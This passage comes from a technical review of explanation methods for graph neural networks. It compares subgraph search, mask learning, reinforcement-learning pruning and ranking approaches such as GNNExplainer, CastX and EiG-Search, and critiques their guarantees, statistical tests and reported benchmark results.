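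The choice of which nodes to try removing first also affects speed and fidelity. When SubgraphX considered only the 12 best-connected nodes at each step, it took 21.5 seconds per molecule and scored 0.61 for fidelity+. With the 12 least-connected nodes, it took 107.2 seconds and scored 0.66. Removing a well-connected node probably speeds up the search because it takes out a large part of the graph, but that part may include edges that the prediction depends on.

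SubgraphX's scoring zeroes features but leaves the graph's structure unchanged. Yuan and colleagues chose this because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. But the search may therefore favour a subgraph that no longer produces the same prediction once the other nodes and edges are removed.

### Peeling from the outside in

In *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations*, Qiu, Che and colleagues (2025) delete edges rather than nodes, in an order based on distance from the target. Their algorithm returns up to $k$ subgraphs, because no single subgraph is likely to be best on every measure. Their motivating example is a Bitcoin address that a model labels illicit. One subgraph might show a "peel chain", in which launderers split off small amounts over a long series of transactions. Another might show a "spindle", in which they route money through many shadow addresses.

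The experiments use fidelity+, fidelity− and sparsity as scores, all converted so that higher is better. One subgraph dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The "skyline" consists of the subgraphs that no other subgraph dominates.

The search, which Qiu and colleagues call onion peeling, works like this:

1. Take the target's full neighbourhood within $L$ hops, where $L$ is the number of layers, and sort its edges by hop.
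2. Delete an edge from the outermost hop to make a new candidate. Try first the deletions with the smallest estimated loss, averaged over the scores.
3. Run the model on the candidate alone and on the graph without it. Keep the candidate if it is factual or counterfactual, and otherwise skip it.
4. If no earlier candidate dominates the new one, add it to the answer. If the answer already has $k$ subgraphs, swap out the one that dominates the fewest candidates, but only if the swap increases the number that the whole answer dominates by a factor of at least $1 + 1/k$.
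5. When a hop has no edges left to try, move one hop inwards.

In an example with $k = 2$ and three outer edges, deleting any one of the three gives an acceptable candidate. The first two candidates fill the two places in the answer. The third would increase the number of dominated candidates by less than the required factor of 3/2, so the algorithm leaves it out but continues deleting edges from it. One of these further deletions fails both tests, and another gives a candidate that replaces one of the first two.

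Starting from the outside makes sense because the full neighbourhood is certain to preserve the prediction, and subgraphs missing only a few of its edges are likely to as well. It also keeps the candidates connected to the target, whereas deleting an inner edge can cut off a whole branch.

However, deleting edges in this order can miss the smallest preserving subgraph. In Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode, each move inwards restarts from the complete neighbourhood at the smaller distance, without any of the outer edges. The search therefore never generates a candidate that keeps an outer edge but drops an inner one. For target P, the smallest preserving subgraphs are the chains P–Q–S and P–R–U. To reach P–Q–S, the search would have to delete the outer edge R–U and the inner edge P–R while keeping the outer edge Q–S. The best it can do is keep three edges, P–Q, P–R and Q–S, which also preserve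 the class.

Step 3 also accepts subgraphs that don't preserve the prediction, since being counterfactual is enough. In example A, the subgraph {q, s, t} scores 0 on its own and loses the label. But removing it from the full graph leaves {p, r}, which also scores 0, so {q, s, t} passes the counterfactual test. A user who wants only subgraphs that preserve the prediction would have to require the factual test.

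### What the (1+ε) guarantee covers

Qiu and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that for every candidate $G$ that the algorithm has verified, the answer contains a subgraph $G'$ with

$$\phi(G) \le (1+\epsilon)\,\phi(G')$$

for every score $\phi$, and with $G'$ at least as good as $G$ on one of them. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $G'$ reaches at least 91% of $G$'s value on each score. The other guarantee is that the answer dominates at least a quarter as many verified candidates as the best possible choice of $k$ subgraphs would, where "dominates" allows the same tolerance.

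Both guarantees apply only to the candidates the algorithm verified. They don't limit how much better an unexamined subgraph could be. For P, the two-edge chains never become candidates, so the guarantees can hold even though the algorithm misses both smallest answers. Qiu and colleagues also describe a version that grows subgraphs outwards from the target, which has the same guarantees but can examine quite different subgraphs. Extending the guarantees to every subgraph would require verifying them all or proving that the skipped ones can't do better.

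The first guarantee also holds only if $k$ is large enough, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose $k = 1$ and two verified candidates have scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Whichever one the algorithm returns, the other is nine times better on one score, so neither can satisfy the guarantee alone for a small $\epsilon$.

The running time is polynomial in the number of verified candidates, each of which requires two runs of the model. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood if the search tries many combinations of deletions. The user can stop at any time and take the current answer, which is an advantage over greedy deletion, whose early subgraphs are nearly as large as the full graph. But if the user stops early, the guarantees cover fewer candidates.

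### Scoring groups of edges

Every method that judges edges by single deletions can miss joint effects. If either of two edges is enough for a prediction, single-edge scores rate both as useless. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, address this with SeeExplainer, which scores groups of edges as units. It works on models that classify whole graphs, in four steps:

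1. **Form coarse groups.** In a graph with $n$ nodes, take the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most links as centres, and assign the other nodes to them by a breadth-first search.
2. **Refine them.** Try splitting each group in two around its two best-connected nodes. Accept the split if the two parts' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the original group's ratio, and repeat.
3. **Score.** Measure how far the model's output falls when each group is missing, and do the same for each edge between groups.
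4. **Select.** Keep every group and every connecting edge whose score is above the average drop from deleting a single edge.

The motivating example is a nitro group, whose bonds lose their meaning when an explainer scores them separately. Chen and colleagues argue that the group contributes more than the sum of its bonds. But under their own deletion score, a group that needs all its edges tends to score less than the sum of its edges' separate scores. In example A, the score is 3 for deleting p, 3 for deleting q, and also 3 for deleting both. The joint score exceeds the sum when edges can replace each other, as with the two interchangeable edges above.

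The groups also depend only on the graph's shape, so they may not match the combinations that the model uses. For example, a plain ring of six atoms has six edges and a ratio of 1. Splitting it into two chains of three atoms gives two ratios of 2/3, which add up to 4/3, so the rule accepts the split. The rule can therefore split six-carbon rings, which are among the structures researchers expect to find in explanations of mutagenicity.

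The threshold in step 4 compares a whole group with a single edge. A group of ten edges can pass even if each matters less than average, so the method tends to produce large explanations. It never checks the predicted class or tries to shrink the result.

SeeExplainer is faster than greedy deletion. It needs one run for each edge to compute the average and one for each group, so a graph with 200 edges takes a few hundred runs rather than 20,100. The stated running time of $O((m+n)\log n)$ covers the grouping but not these runs.

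Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with both GIN and GCN, scoring explanations by fidelity+ minus fidelity−. It came first in all 20 comparisons. With a GCN on Mutagenicity, it scored 87.7%, against 57.7% for EiG-Search, the next best. On IMDB-BINARY, a collection of networks of actors, the scores were 48.3% and 24.1%. Removing either part of the explanation lowered the score. On Mutagenicity, the groups alone scored 54.2% and the connecting edges alone scored 53.5%.

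These margins probably overstate the benefit of grouping. The reported scores are averages over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9, but SeeExplainer has no size setting, and its score varied by less than one part in ten million across the levels. That suggests it kept the same subgraph at every level, while the other explainers had to cut theirs to as little as a tenth of the graph. A larger subgraph can score better because it contains more of what the model uses. A fairer test would give every explainer the same number of edges and include greedy deletion and random-order passes in the comparison.

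## Learning which edge to delete next

Greedy deletion misses the smallest subgraph in example A because it ignores how one deletion affects later ones. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of choices by giving it a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, the agent becomes more likely to make choices that lead to a high total reward, including rewards several steps later.

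*CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains such an agent to explain models that classify whole graphs. It builds on RC-Explainer, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*. RC-Explainer starts with no edges and adds one at a time, while CastX starts with the full graph and deletes one at a time.

### How the agent chooses an edge

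The state is the current subgraph, and an action deletes one of its edges. A neural network called the policy network makes the choice:

1. For each remaining edge, combine the vectors of its two end nodes and any features of the edge into one vector.
2. Pool the information from the whole current subgraph into another vector.
3. Give each edge a score based on these two vectors, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
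4. Pick an edge according to these probabilities, delete it and repeat.

Training makes a deletion more likely if high rewards follow it. For the deletion at step $k$, the relevant total is

$$R_k + \gamma R_{k+1} + \gamma^2 R_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\Omega} R_{k+\Omega},$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. Yu and colleagues tried values of 2, 4 and 8 for $\Omega$, the number of further steps to include.

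Example A shows why this can help. Suppose the agent earns +1 for each deletion that preserves the label and −1 for each that changes it. Deleting p and then q earns +1 twice, but the third deletion breaks the other group and earns −1. Deleting r, s and t earns +1 three times. Starting with r, which greedy deletion rejects, therefore gives a higher total over three steps. The agent must still learn to recognise such cases from the vectors, and it is not guaranteed to find the smallest subgraph.

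Once trained, the agent can explain new graphs without testing every possible deletion on the original model. It must still score every remaining edge at each step, which can be slow for large graphs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RC-Explainer took 0.68 seconds per molecule but 23.8 seconds per Reddit graph, compared with 2.14 seconds for GNNExplainer. The Reddit graphs average about 595 edges, so keeping 20% of them takes 119 steps for a method that adds edges and 476 for one that deletes them.

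Different sequences of choices can also produce the same subgraph; ten deletions, for example, can be made in about 3.6 million orders. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks*, criticise earlier sequential methods for failing to combine what they learn from different orders. Their GFlowExplainer adds nodes one at a time and learns to produce each subgraph with a probability proportional to its reward. For target P, whose two chains are equally good explanations, it should return each chain equally often, whereas an agent that only maximises reward can settle on one.

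### What the reward measures

For a subgraph $S$ and the class $\hat{y}$ that the model predicted on the full graph, CastX measures the effect of deleting edge $e$ as

$$A(e) = P(\hat{y} \mid S)\,\log \frac{P(\hat{y} \mid S \setminus \{e\})}{P(\hat{y} \mid S)}.$$

The effect is zero if the probability stays the same and negative if it falls. In one of Wang and colleagues' molecules, the model assigns the class "mutagenic" a probability of 0.72 given one nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.95 given two. Deleting the second bond therefore has an effect of 0.95 × log(0.72/0.95), or about −0.26.

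CastX averages this effect over a set of randomly altered copies of the graph. The reward is

$$R = \bar{A}(e) - \lambda\,\text{Var}\big(\bar{A}(e)\big) \pm 1,$$

where $\bar{A}(e)$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for an uncertain one. The last term is +1 if the model gives the remaining subgraph the right label and −1 if it gives a wrong one.

The last term usually matters most. In the published molecule example, the effects of five deletions range from −0.001 to −0.06, so a change of label outweighs all five combined. The average effect mainly helps the agent choose between deletions that don't change the label.

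Yu and colleagues treat the effect of a deletion as never positive, but deleting an edge that supports another class raises the probability of the predicted one. In example B, deleting b would have a positive effect for this reason. The agent therefore has an incentive to remove opposing evidence, even when the model used that evidence to make its prediction.

### Why average over altered copies?

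CastX makes the copies by randomly adding and removing edges while trying to preserve properties such as connectivity and the degree distribution. Yu and colleagues tried keeping each edge with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, adding at most three edges, and making at most 30 copies. They call these variants of one graph a "cohort", though they are not a sample of real molecules or Reddit threads.

If the effect of a deletion has variance $\sigma^2$ across copies, and the effects in any two copies have correlation $\rho$, the average over $n$ copies has variance

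$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\sigma^2.$$

With ten copies and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 55%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 50%. The copies share most of their edges, so some correlation seems likely. Yu and colleagues argue that the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but this holds only if the correlation is zero.

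The bigger problem is that this variance comes from altering the graph. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so the effect of deleting one edge from one graph has no variance to reduce. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of how much the edge matters in similar graphs, which is a different quantity.

For example, with target P, deleting P–Q from the full graph leaves the class unchanged because the chain P–R–U remains. Suppose each copy includes P–Q and keeps each of the other three edges with a probability of 0.9. In about 17% of the copies, Q–S is present but the other chain is broken, so deleting P–Q changes the class. The average effect shows that P–Q can act as a backup, but it doesn't show what happens when one deletes P–Q from the full graph.

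### A significance test for each edge

CastX uses a permutation test to decide which edges to keep. The null hypothesis is that deleting the edge has no average effect. The test works as follows:

1. For every altered copy, measure the model's support for the predicted class with the edge and without it.
2. Calculate the difference between the two averages.
3. Put all the measurements together, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate the difference between the groups' averages.
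4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose difference is at least as large as the original one.
5. Keep the edge if the p-value is below 0.1, and otherwise delete it.

Yu and colleagues follow five late deletions in a molecule that the model classifies as mutagenic:

| Bond | Effect score | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon–hydrogen | −0.001 | 0.62 | delete |
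| Carbon–hydrogen | −0.001 | 0.78 | delete |
| Carbon–carbon | −0.005 | 0.50 | delete |
| Carbon–nitrogen | −0.007 | 0.12 | delete |
| Oxygen–nitrogen | −0.06 | 0.076 | keep and stop |

Five edges remain when the deletions stop. The result makes chemical sense, because oxygen–nitrogen bonds belong to the nitro groups that chemists associate with mutagenicity, but it depends on the cut-off. At the common level of 0.05, the test would have allowed the oxygen–nitrogen deletion too, and at 0.15 the deletions would have stopped one bond earlier.

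### Failing to find an effect

A bond with a p-value of 0.62 may still have an effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value means only that the data would not be unusual if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. The same data may fit a large effect just as well.

*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* illustrates this with two simulated experiments, both with a p-value of about 0.6. The first compares groups of 50 with averages of 1,000 and 990, and its 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −30 to 50. The second compares groups of three with averages of 1,000 and 950, and its interval runs from −177 to 277. The first experiment suggests that any effect is small, while the second gives almost no information about the effect.

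CastX would delete the edge in both cases. Because it deletes an edge unless the test finds an effect, a weaker test produces a smaller explanation. That looks like an improvement if one judges explanations by their size.

CastX's shuffling can weaken its test because step 3 ignores that each copy provides a pair of measurements, one with the edge and one without. Simpson, Lyday and colleagues (2013), in *A permutation testing framework to compare groups of brain networks*, explain that a test on paired networks should swap the two labels only within each pair. Suppose the support in five copies is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and deleting an edge lowers each value by exactly 0.02. Swapping within pairs gives a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06, so the edge is kept. Shuffling all ten values together gives 0.83, because the differences between copies hide the consistent drop, so the edge is deleted.

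The number of copies also matters. *Permutation tests for experimental data* (Holt and Sullivan, 2023) shows that small samples limit how low a p-value can be. With three copies, CastX's six measurements can be split in 20 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Because this is not below the 0.1 threshold, an exact version of the test would delete every edge, however important.

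A very large number of copies can make almost any difference statistically significant. White, Rassweiler and colleagues describe this problem in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, where it arises because researchers can run more simulations. They also argue that the null hypothesis is often known to be false from the start. Both points apply here, since anyone can generate more altered graphs, and most edges that reach the output probably change it at least slightly. White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the effect instead of its significance.

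An equivalence test would fit the purpose better. As Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*, the researcher first decides which effects are too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives the example of treating changes of less than 5% in a protein's expression as negligible. A pruning method could delete an edge only if the data rule out an average drop in probability of more than 0.02. It would then tend to keep edges when measurements are noisy.

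One run of the model shows whether a subgraph preserves the prediction on the actual graph, so none of these tests is necessary for that purpose. The agent could also learn when to stop. *MechRL* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem, pruning the connections between a model's internal components. Its agent starts with 3,000 candidate connections and cuts them in batches. After each batch, it runs the model once to check how well the remaining connections reproduce the model's behaviour. Stopping is one of the agent's possible actions.

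### Results on molecules, Reddit threads and images

Yu and colleagues tested CastX on three datasets. Mutagenicity contains molecules, REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains 4,999 graphs of Reddit discussions in five classes, and Visual Genome contains images with graphs of the objects in them and how they relate. Their main score, ACC@µ, is the share of test graphs for which the model predicts the same class when only a fraction µ of the edges remains:

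$$\text{ACC@}\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G_i^{\mu}) = f(G_i)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $N$ is the number of test graphs and $G_i^{\mu}$ contains the explainer's chosen edges. At $\mu = 20\%$, a molecule with 31 bonds keeps seven. Despite its name, the score measures agreement with the model's original prediction, not accuracy.

The second score, contrastivity, compares an explainer's ranking of edges for the predicted class with its rankings for other classes. It is the absolute value of the correlation between these rankings, and lower values are better. The baselines include Gem and OrphicX, which also try to estimate causal effects, and CiRLExplainer, which uses reinforcement learning. One version of CastX measures effects on the original graph without averaging over copies.

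| Explainer | ACC@20%: Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome | Contrastivity: Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| PGExplainer | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.20 | **0.15** | 0.42 |
| Gem | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| OrphicX | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
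| CiRLExplainer | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| CastX without averaging | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CastX | **0.99** | **0.49** | **0.79** | **0.16** | 0.24 | **0.15** |

CastX has the best ACC@20% on all three datasets, but its lead is small. It beats the best rival by three points on Mutagenicity and one point on Reddit. One point on Reddit is about ten of the roughly 1,000 test graphs, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues report gains of 10.92% on Mutagenicity and 17.03% on Reddit, but these are close to CastX's margins over the average of the six rivals.

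On Reddit, CastX's subgraphs fail to preserve the predicted class more than half the time, even with about 119 edges left in an average graph. GNNExplainer's 0.10 is below the 0.20 expected from guessing evenly among five classes, so its subgraphs seem to push the model towards particular wrong classes.

Averaging over copies adds two to four points to ACC@20%. Agreement averaged over fractions between 10% and 100% also rises, from 0.93 to 0.95 on Mutagenicity, from 0.52 to 0.55 on Reddit and from 0.90 to 0.92 on Visual Genome. Without averaging, CastX does no better than CiRLExplainer on Mutagenicity and slightly worse on Reddit. Yu and colleagues also attribute part of CastX's success to the permutation test, but the table doesn't include a version that omits only the test.

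Competing methods may be stronger than Yu and colleagues' comparison with CastX suggests. Yu and colleagues report average agreement for RC-Explainer of 0.91 on Mutagenicity and 0.84 on Visual Genome, but Wang and colleagues had reported 0.964 and 0.901 on the same measure. The earlier Mutagenicity figure is higher than CastX's 0.95. Wang and colleagues also reported 0.917 on Visual Genome for Grad-CAM, a fast gradient-based method missing from the newer comparison, which is close to CastX's 0.92. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two experiments split the data differently and may have explained different models.

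On Reddit, PGExplainer beats CastX on contrastivity, with 0.15 against 0.24 (lower is better). The score is hard to interpret, however, because it is the absolute correlation between the edge rankings for different classes. Random rankings would have correlations near zero and so score very well. With only two classes, any deletion that lowers one class's probability raises the other's by the same amount, so ranking edges by their exact effects gives opposite orders for the two classes. These correct rankings have an absolute correlation of 1, the worst possible score.

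When Yu and colleagues randomly added or removed 10% of the edges, CastX's average agreement on Visual Genome fell by 1.01%, while that of the other methods fell by an average of 3.47% after additions and 5.21% after removals. But this test favours CastX, because it trains on copies of graphs with edges randomly added and removed.

### Which label the reward uses

According to the published formula, the +1 or −1 in CastX's reward depends on the graph's true label, while ACC@µ depends on the model's prediction. When the model is wrong, a subgraph that preserves its prediction therefore earns −1 and one that corrects it earns +1. This trains the agent to find edges that correct the model's mistakes instead of edges that explain them.

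Wang and colleagues' model for the Reddit data had an accuracy of 0.644, so with a similar model the true and predicted labels would conflict on more than a third of the test graphs. They may conflict less often on the training graphs, where the agent learns. The formula may also simply be loosely written, since Yu and colleagues use the same symbol for the true label and the model's output. RC-Explainer avoids the problem by using the predicted class in its reward, and CastX could do the same.

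## Scoring all edges first and cutting the list afterwards

The main alternative to greedy deletion is to score all the edges at once, sort them and keep the highest-scoring ones. This is much faster because greedy deletion tests every remaining edge again after each deletion, which takes up to 20,100 runs of the model for a graph with 200 edges. The user can also choose the size of the explanation after the edges are scored. However, each larger explanation has to contain all the smaller ones, and an edge's score may not reflect how its effect depends on other edges.

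### GNNExplainer's objective

GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph that tells us most about the prediction. Leaving out the node features, Ying and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{G_S} MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

The mutual information $MI$ is the amount by which knowing the subgraph $G_S$ reduces uncertainty about the class $Y$, as measured by the entropy $H$. Since $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph, maximizing $MI$ means choosing the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty in the model's prediction.

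Taken literally, this objective can favour a subgraph that makes the model confident in a different class from the one it originally predicted. For example, class probabilities of (0.01, 0.99) have lower entropy than (0.90, 0.10), even though the predicted class has changed. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by optimising a version that maximises the probability of the originally predicted class, $\hat{y}$.

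There are too many subgraphs to try, so GNNExplainer learns a soft mask instead:

1. Give each edge $e$ an adjustable number $M_e$, and use the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to turn it into a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the adjacency matrix by the mask and run the model.
3. Compute a loss, which He and Mishne write in the form
$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X) + \alpha \sum_e \sigma(M_e) + \beta H(\sigma(M)).$$
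4. Change the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat this 100 to 300 times.
5. Find the highest threshold that leaves at least a chosen number of edges, and remove the edges below it. When explaining a node, keep only the connected piece that contains it.

The second term of the loss penalises large masks, with $\alpha = 0.005$ in the original experiments. The third penalises values near 1/2. For real datasets, Ying and colleagues set the size in step 5 to ten.

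Ying and colleagues justify GNNExplainer's soft mask by treating each value as the probability that an edge is present, independently of the others. Ideally, the method would average the loss over many random subgraphs, but it instead runs the model once on the average graph. If the loss is convex, this gives a lower bound on the average loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee a low average. Ying and colleagues incorrectly state that it is an upper bound. They acknowledge that neural networks generally aren't convex, so the support for this shortcut comes from their experiments.

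### What the size penalty can do

The penalty removes an edge only if the edge adds very little to the model's confidence. In the five-paper example, the links T–A and A–C both make "neural networks" more likely. Dropping A–C from this pair raises $-\log P$ by about 0.002 and lowers the penalty by 0.005, so the loss is lower for T–A alone, which is the smallest preserving subgraph.

In example B, edges a, b and c add +1, −2 and +2 to a total. Suppose the label's probability is the sigmoid of that total. Removing b raises the probability and reduces the penalty, so b is removed. Removing a as well would raise $-\log P$ by 0.078 but reduce the penalty by only 0.005, so a and c both stay, although either edge alone would preserve the label. A larger $\alpha$ would remove a, but no single value gives the smallest subgraph for every prediction.

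The threshold in step 5 sets the final size. If the user asks for ten edges, GNNExplainer returns about ten, even if two would have given a lower loss.

### Why a good soft mask can become a bad subgraph

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls a mask "soft" if its values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and "hard" if they are each either 0 or 1. Turning a soft mask into a hard one with a threshold can change the prediction.

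Suppose each of ten edges adds 1 to a total and the label holds when the total is above 4. A soft mask with 0.45 on every edge gives a total of 4.5, so the label holds. A threshold of 0.5 then removes all ten edges, and the label no longer holds. The size penalty doesn't discourage such masks. Ten edges at 0.5 give the same total and the same penalty as five edges at 1, so only the entropy term favours the five whole edges.

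In *RISE*, Qu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a threshold that keeps an edge with a mask value of 0.70 and removes one with 0.68. They split the final subgraph's loss into the loss under the soft mask and the difference between the model's outputs under the soft and hard masks. For a loss such as absolute error, the sum of these two parts is an upper bound. Training targets only the first part. Qu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in dense graphs, where many small differences can add up. The difference between the soft and hard masks may explain why Himmelhuber and colleagues found that thresholding changed the predicted class for 19% of GNNExplainer's subgraphs.

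One remedy is to apply the threshold during training. *Beyond Edge Deletion* runs the model with a hard mask, cut at 0.5, but computes the gradients as if there were no threshold. If all ten edges had a mask value of 0.45, the model would run without any edges, and the failure would show up in the loss. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, is a heuristic, because the gradients aren't those of the function the model computes.

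A soft mask can also fail to find the right edges in the first place. In example A, p and q together add 3 to a score, r, s and t together add 4, and the label needs at least 3. An MLP could compute this score as

$$3\max(0,\, p+q-1) + 4\max(0,\, r+s+t-2),$$

where each letter stands for that edge's mask value. The formula is correct for every real subgraph, but it is flat over much of the range in between. GNNExplainer starts from random values that average 1/2. Suppose they are all close to 1/2, the label's probability is the sigmoid of the score minus 2.5, and there is no entropy term. If p and q start with a sum above 1, the gradient pushes both towards 1 and the method finds {p, q}. If their sum starts below 1, no edge has any effect on the score, so the size penalty lowers all five values and the final ranking simply repeats the random starting order. Each outcome happens about half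 the time. This may be one reason why Di Mauro and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's rankings varied between restarts.

### GraphMask: as few edges as the output allows

GNNExplainer sets a price per edge and accepts whatever change in output results. GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, sets the acceptable change and then minimises the number of edges:

$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{L} \sum_{e} \mathbb{1}\big[z_e^{(k)} \neq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\big] \leq \beta.$$

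Here $z_e^{(k)}$ is the gate on edge $e$ in layer $k$, $D$ measures how far the output $f$ has moved, and $\beta$ is the tolerance (not the entropy weight in GNNExplainer's loss). To solve this by gradient descent, GraphMask adds $\lambda(D - \beta)$ to the edge count. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the output is outside the tolerance, which increases the penalty for further deletions, and falls while the output is within it.

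The count includes every gate that isn't exactly zero, because even a small gate value can let information through. This count has no useful gradient, so GraphMask draws each gate from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and adjusts the probability that the gate is open. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' experiments, these probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold has much less effect on which edges are kept.

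GraphMask also trains one small network on many examples instead of fitting a new mask to each prediction. The network predicts whether an edge's gate should be open from the edge's message and its two end nodes. Schlichtkrull and colleagues do this to avoid what they call hindsight bias, where a search for edges that reproduce a known prediction finds a shortcut the model never used.

They tested this on their task of comparing black and blue edges, where the model uses every edge of both colours:

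| Method | Share of kept edges that the model used | Share of used edges that the method kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained across examples | 98.8% | 100.0% |

When the goal is to find the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, GNNExplainer gives nearly the same result as exhaustive search. It does badly here only when the goal is to find every edge the model used. GraphMask trained across examples addresses a different problem, and its subgraphs can be much larger than necessary.

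This difference matters in a model that answers questions from several documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, most of them in the first of three layers, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted the gates to each example separately, 91.0% of the kept edges were in the last layer and 0.4% in the first. Yet removing the first layer's edges lowered accuracy by 26%, while removing the last layer's edges lowered it by 7%.

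GraphMask's constraint applies to the sum over all training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that any one prediction stays within the tolerance. Checking a prediction requires running the model on the masked graph. GraphMask also chooses edges separately for each layer, so an explanation in terms of the input graph has to include every edge that it keeps in at least one layer.

### EiG-Search: one ranking and its prefixes

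EiG-Search, from Lu and colleagues, needs no training. It first gives every edge a score that they call a "linear gradient":

$$s(e) = \frac{\phi(A) - \phi(A^{e})}{|A - A^{e}|}.$$

$\phi$ is the model's output for the predicted class, and $A^e$ is the adjacency matrix with the weight of edge $e$ set to a baseline, normally zero. In an unweighted graph, the denominator is the same for every edge, so the ranking depends only on how much removing each edge lowers the output. He and Mishne point out that this is occlusion, the first round of greedy deletion.

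EiG-Search then sorts the edges from highest to lowest score and considers the top edge, the top two, the top three and so on. These are the nested prefixes of the list. It returns the prefix with the largest value of fidelity+ minus fidelity−. Written out for a subgraph $S$, this is

$$\big[\phi(G) - \phi(G \setminus S)\big] - \big[\phi(G) - \phi(S)\big] = \phi(S) - \phi(G \setminus S).$$

The full graph's output cancels out, so the best prefix is the one that supports the predicted class most strongly on its own, compared with the edges left out.

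Ranking a graph's $m$ edges first reduces the candidates from $2^m$ subsets to $m$ prefixes of the ranked list. For a molecule with 31 bonds, that is 31 candidates instead of about 2.1 billion. EiG-Search needs one run per edge to compute the scores and two per prefix to compare the candidates, or about 600 runs for 200 edges. On Mutagenicity, Lu and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds per explanation, against 1.44 seconds for GNNExplainer and 419.8 seconds for SubgraphX.

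Choosing the size separately for each graph also allows larger explanations for the graphs that need them. Lu and colleagues compare a molecule with one nitro group and another with two. If the model's prediction depends on nitro groups, the second molecule needs a larger explanation, so a fixed number of edges can't suit both.

### Subgraphs that no prefix contains

In example A, deleting p or q lowers the score by 3, while deleting r, s or t lowers it by 4. The ranking therefore starts with r, s and t:

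| Prefix | Score on the prefix alone | Score on the other edges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| r, s | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| r, s, t | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| r, s, t, p | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| r, s, t, p, q | 7 | 0 | 7 |

No prefix equals {p, q}, the smallest preserving subgraph, so no rule for choosing a prefix can find it. EiG-Search doesn't return the shortest preserving prefix, {r, s, t}, either. Adding p to that prefix doesn't raise its score, but it removes one of the pair {p, q} from the edges left out, which increases the difference. The difference is largest for the full graph, which Lu and colleagues include among the candidates in their text. Their pseudocode, however, tries only prefixes of 2 to $m-1$ edges, so it would return {r, s, t, p} and can never return a single edge, even when one is enough.

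Target P, which has the two chains P–Q–S and P–R–U, shows a different problem. If each edge is scored by how much deleting it reduces the lead of "neural networks", the outer links, Q–S and R–U, score 4 each and the inner links score 3 each. The top two edges are therefore the outer links, which can't reach P without the inner ones. The shortest prefix of the ranked list that preserves the prediction has three edges, for example Q–S, R–U and P–Q. Keeping only the piece connected to the target, as GNNExplainer does, would remove R–U and leave a smallest preserving subgraph.

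Lu and colleagues also applied their prefix search to the rankings of other explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and it consistently improved their scores. This is limited evidence for the search, because it picks the prefix that scores highest on the measure the experiment reports. Comparing these results with EiG-Search's is more informative, because every method used the same search and EiG-Search still scored higher. Chen and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, also found that EiG-Search scored higher than GNNExplainer in 19 of 20 comparisons, again on fidelity+ minus fidelity−.

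### Greedy PIG: scoring again after each choice

Greedy PIG is a compromise between scoring the edges once and testing each one again in every round. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, build it on integrated gradients, which they run repeatedly:

1. Start with no edges selected.
2. Fix the weights of the selected edges at 1. Raise the others together from 0 to 1 and add up the gradients for each.
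3. Select the edge, or the few edges, with the highest totals.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of rounds.

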